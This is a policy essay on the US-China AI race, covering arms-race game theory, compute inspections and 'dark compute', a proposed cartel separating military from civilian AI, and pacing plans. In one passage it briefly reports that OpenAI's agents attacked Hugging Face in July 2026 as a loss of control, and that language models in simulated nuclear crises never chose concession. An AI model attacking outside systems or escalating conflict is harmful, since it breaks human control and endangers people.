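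Kreps fears a long wait more than haste. She compares such a wait to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other's capabilities and limits and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also hopes AGI would help leaders avoid war by forecasting, for instance, how a rival would react to a blockade. If two governments ran the same simulations, they might at least agree about the likely consequences.

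Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. The delay she wants to shorten would therefore last for decades.

Kreps's advice works only if faster development doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose each year of uncertainty carries a 1% chance of a major war. The total risk over 25 years is about 22%, and cutting the wait to five years reduces it to about 5%. But if haste raises the yearly risk to 5%, the total over those five years is about 23%, and the countries have gained nothing.

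She tries to meet this condition by asking for openness, such as published test results and disclosure of how much computing power developers use. She admits that this creates another prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress loses out if its rival hides its own. Her hope for machine forecasts also looks premature, since none of the three language models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises ever chose a concession. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Brundage feared this sort of failure of control, though one incident can't show that competition was to blame. On present evidence his case is stronger, at least while governments keep most of their work secret.

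### Whether race talk fulfils itself

Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. When Washington spends more to win the race, Beijing sees a threat and spends more too, which then seems to prove Washington right. Werner (2024) adds in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that warnings meant for American politicians also reach Chinese ones. If Beijing believed that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, it would try either to catch up or to stop the technology, perhaps by seizing Taiwan.

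Years of such talk in America don't yet seem to have been enough to make China determined to race to superintelligence, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes. China's reluctance to buy American chips is consistent with this.

China has responded more clearly to what the United States does. After Washington restricted chip exports, Beijing limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. This was its third in a decade, so China would probably have spent some of the money anyway. The American controls seem to have made China want more independence from American suppliers, but not to have led to a crash programme to build AGI.

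Talk of a race may have had more effect in the United States. Vice-President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. An official who believes that would find almost any safety rule too burdensome. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they would weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, as governments do with medicines and cars. They also think a reputation for safe and reliable AI could itself be a source of leadership.

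A state can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a rival is acting out of fear when it is actually cheating. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and three years later it and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme, which the convention had no inspectors to detect. Abraham and colleagues cite this treaty as an example of rivals agreeing on restraint, but one side held back while the other raced. The United States could withstand the mistake because it still had nuclear weapons. Being deceived would be far more dangerous if AI could defeat nuclear deterrence.

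Werner accepts that companies would be right to raise the alarm if China were going all out and Washington were lagging behind. When she wrote, China was about a year behind. American officials could decide in advance what evidence would convince them that China was going all out, such as orders to merge the leading Chinese laboratories or to stop them publishing their best models. Companies would then find it harder to present every new Chinese model as an emergency, and officials would find it harder to dismiss a real emergency.

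### What inspectors could check

Restraint is much safer if each side can see what the other is doing. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage suggests starting with computing power. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large clusters use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count chips more easily than assess software. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

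A count of chips would not show who really controls them, what they are doing or how good the developer's methods are. Brundage proposes accounting for as much computing power as possible and reducing the remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to a safe level. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 95% of them, the other 50,000 would still be enough for half of a 100,000-chip cluster. Better methods would also weaken any limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a developer under a fixed cap could achieve what had once needed eight times as much.

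Chips might confirm what kind of work they are doing without revealing the details, but the technology needs more research. Brundage would also reward countries that comply, for instance with access to new chips, and cut off those that cheat. Such agreements took years to negotiate in the nuclear age, and he wants to start before a crisis.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a state project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy. This would make it easy to inspect without exposing other secrets, as with a nuclear reactor. But today's frontier developers use similar chips and data centres to train new models and to serve paying customers, so the difference may be much less obvious than they expect.

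In another chapter, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reach almost the opposite conclusion. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and are mixed throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to detect cheating would also see trade secrets and military weaknesses. The two pairs are partly discussing different agreements. A limit on the largest training runs would require inspectors to find a few enormous clusters, but a ban on military AI would require them to examine software in ordinary offices, factories and drones.

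### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form a cartel that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI rather than limit AI itself. The cartel's members might put digital marks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions. Members would share advanced military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules.

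Rivals have made their weapons easier to recognise before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s, both countries had put many of their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither country had done it for arms control.

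Companies might join a cartel for money. American chemical companies supported joining the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Similarly, a government could refuse to buy AI from companies outside the cartel.

The scheme's obvious weakness is that an army could cheat by leaving its systems unmarked. Vaynman and Volpe want audits to catch this, but audits bring back some of the secrecy problem. Current American practice also works against the scheme, since Hegseth's strategy relies on commercial models.

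They admit in a note that the cartel could work only if cheating brought no large or lasting advantage and if the first country with AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. The cartel could therefore make ordinary military competition safer, but it offers little protection against the kind of race Aschenbrenner describes.

### Pacing without a treaty

Some precautions protect a country whatever China does, such as developers securing their models against theft. Frelinger and Mueller, who want a more resilient AI industry, would also prepare defences against hostile military AI, so that falling behind temporarily would do less harm.

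In the stag hunt above, better defences would raise the payoff for holding back alone. If that payoff rose from 1 to 1.8, the United States could hold back as long as it saw more than a one-in-six chance that China would too. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint for a similar purpose. Defences do not require trust, and they remain useful if an agreement fails.

Amodei's September 2026 plan to pace AI development also starts with a step that companies can take alone, but its next step, limits agreed among democracies, depends on the American lead. With a lead of seven months, American companies could pause for three months and still be four months ahead, provided China continued at the same pace. A second three-month pause would leave them one month ahead. A lead can therefore give companies time to solve a specific safety problem, but it can't sustain a permanent slowdown. The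 lead might last longer if Chinese developers slowed down too, as ChinaTalk expects.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown that month, insisting that the United States leads China and will continue to do so. If he thinks that winning decides everything and that losing control of AI is very unlikely, the race as he sees it is a prisoner's dilemma, and his refusal makes sense. But a short pause is least risky for a country that is sure of its lead.

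His refusal may also affect what China does. If Chinese leaders will hold back only when they expect the United States to do the same, a public promise never to slow down gives them a reason to race. An offer that left chip controls as they are would test whether Beijing objects to restraint itself or only to Amodei's terms.
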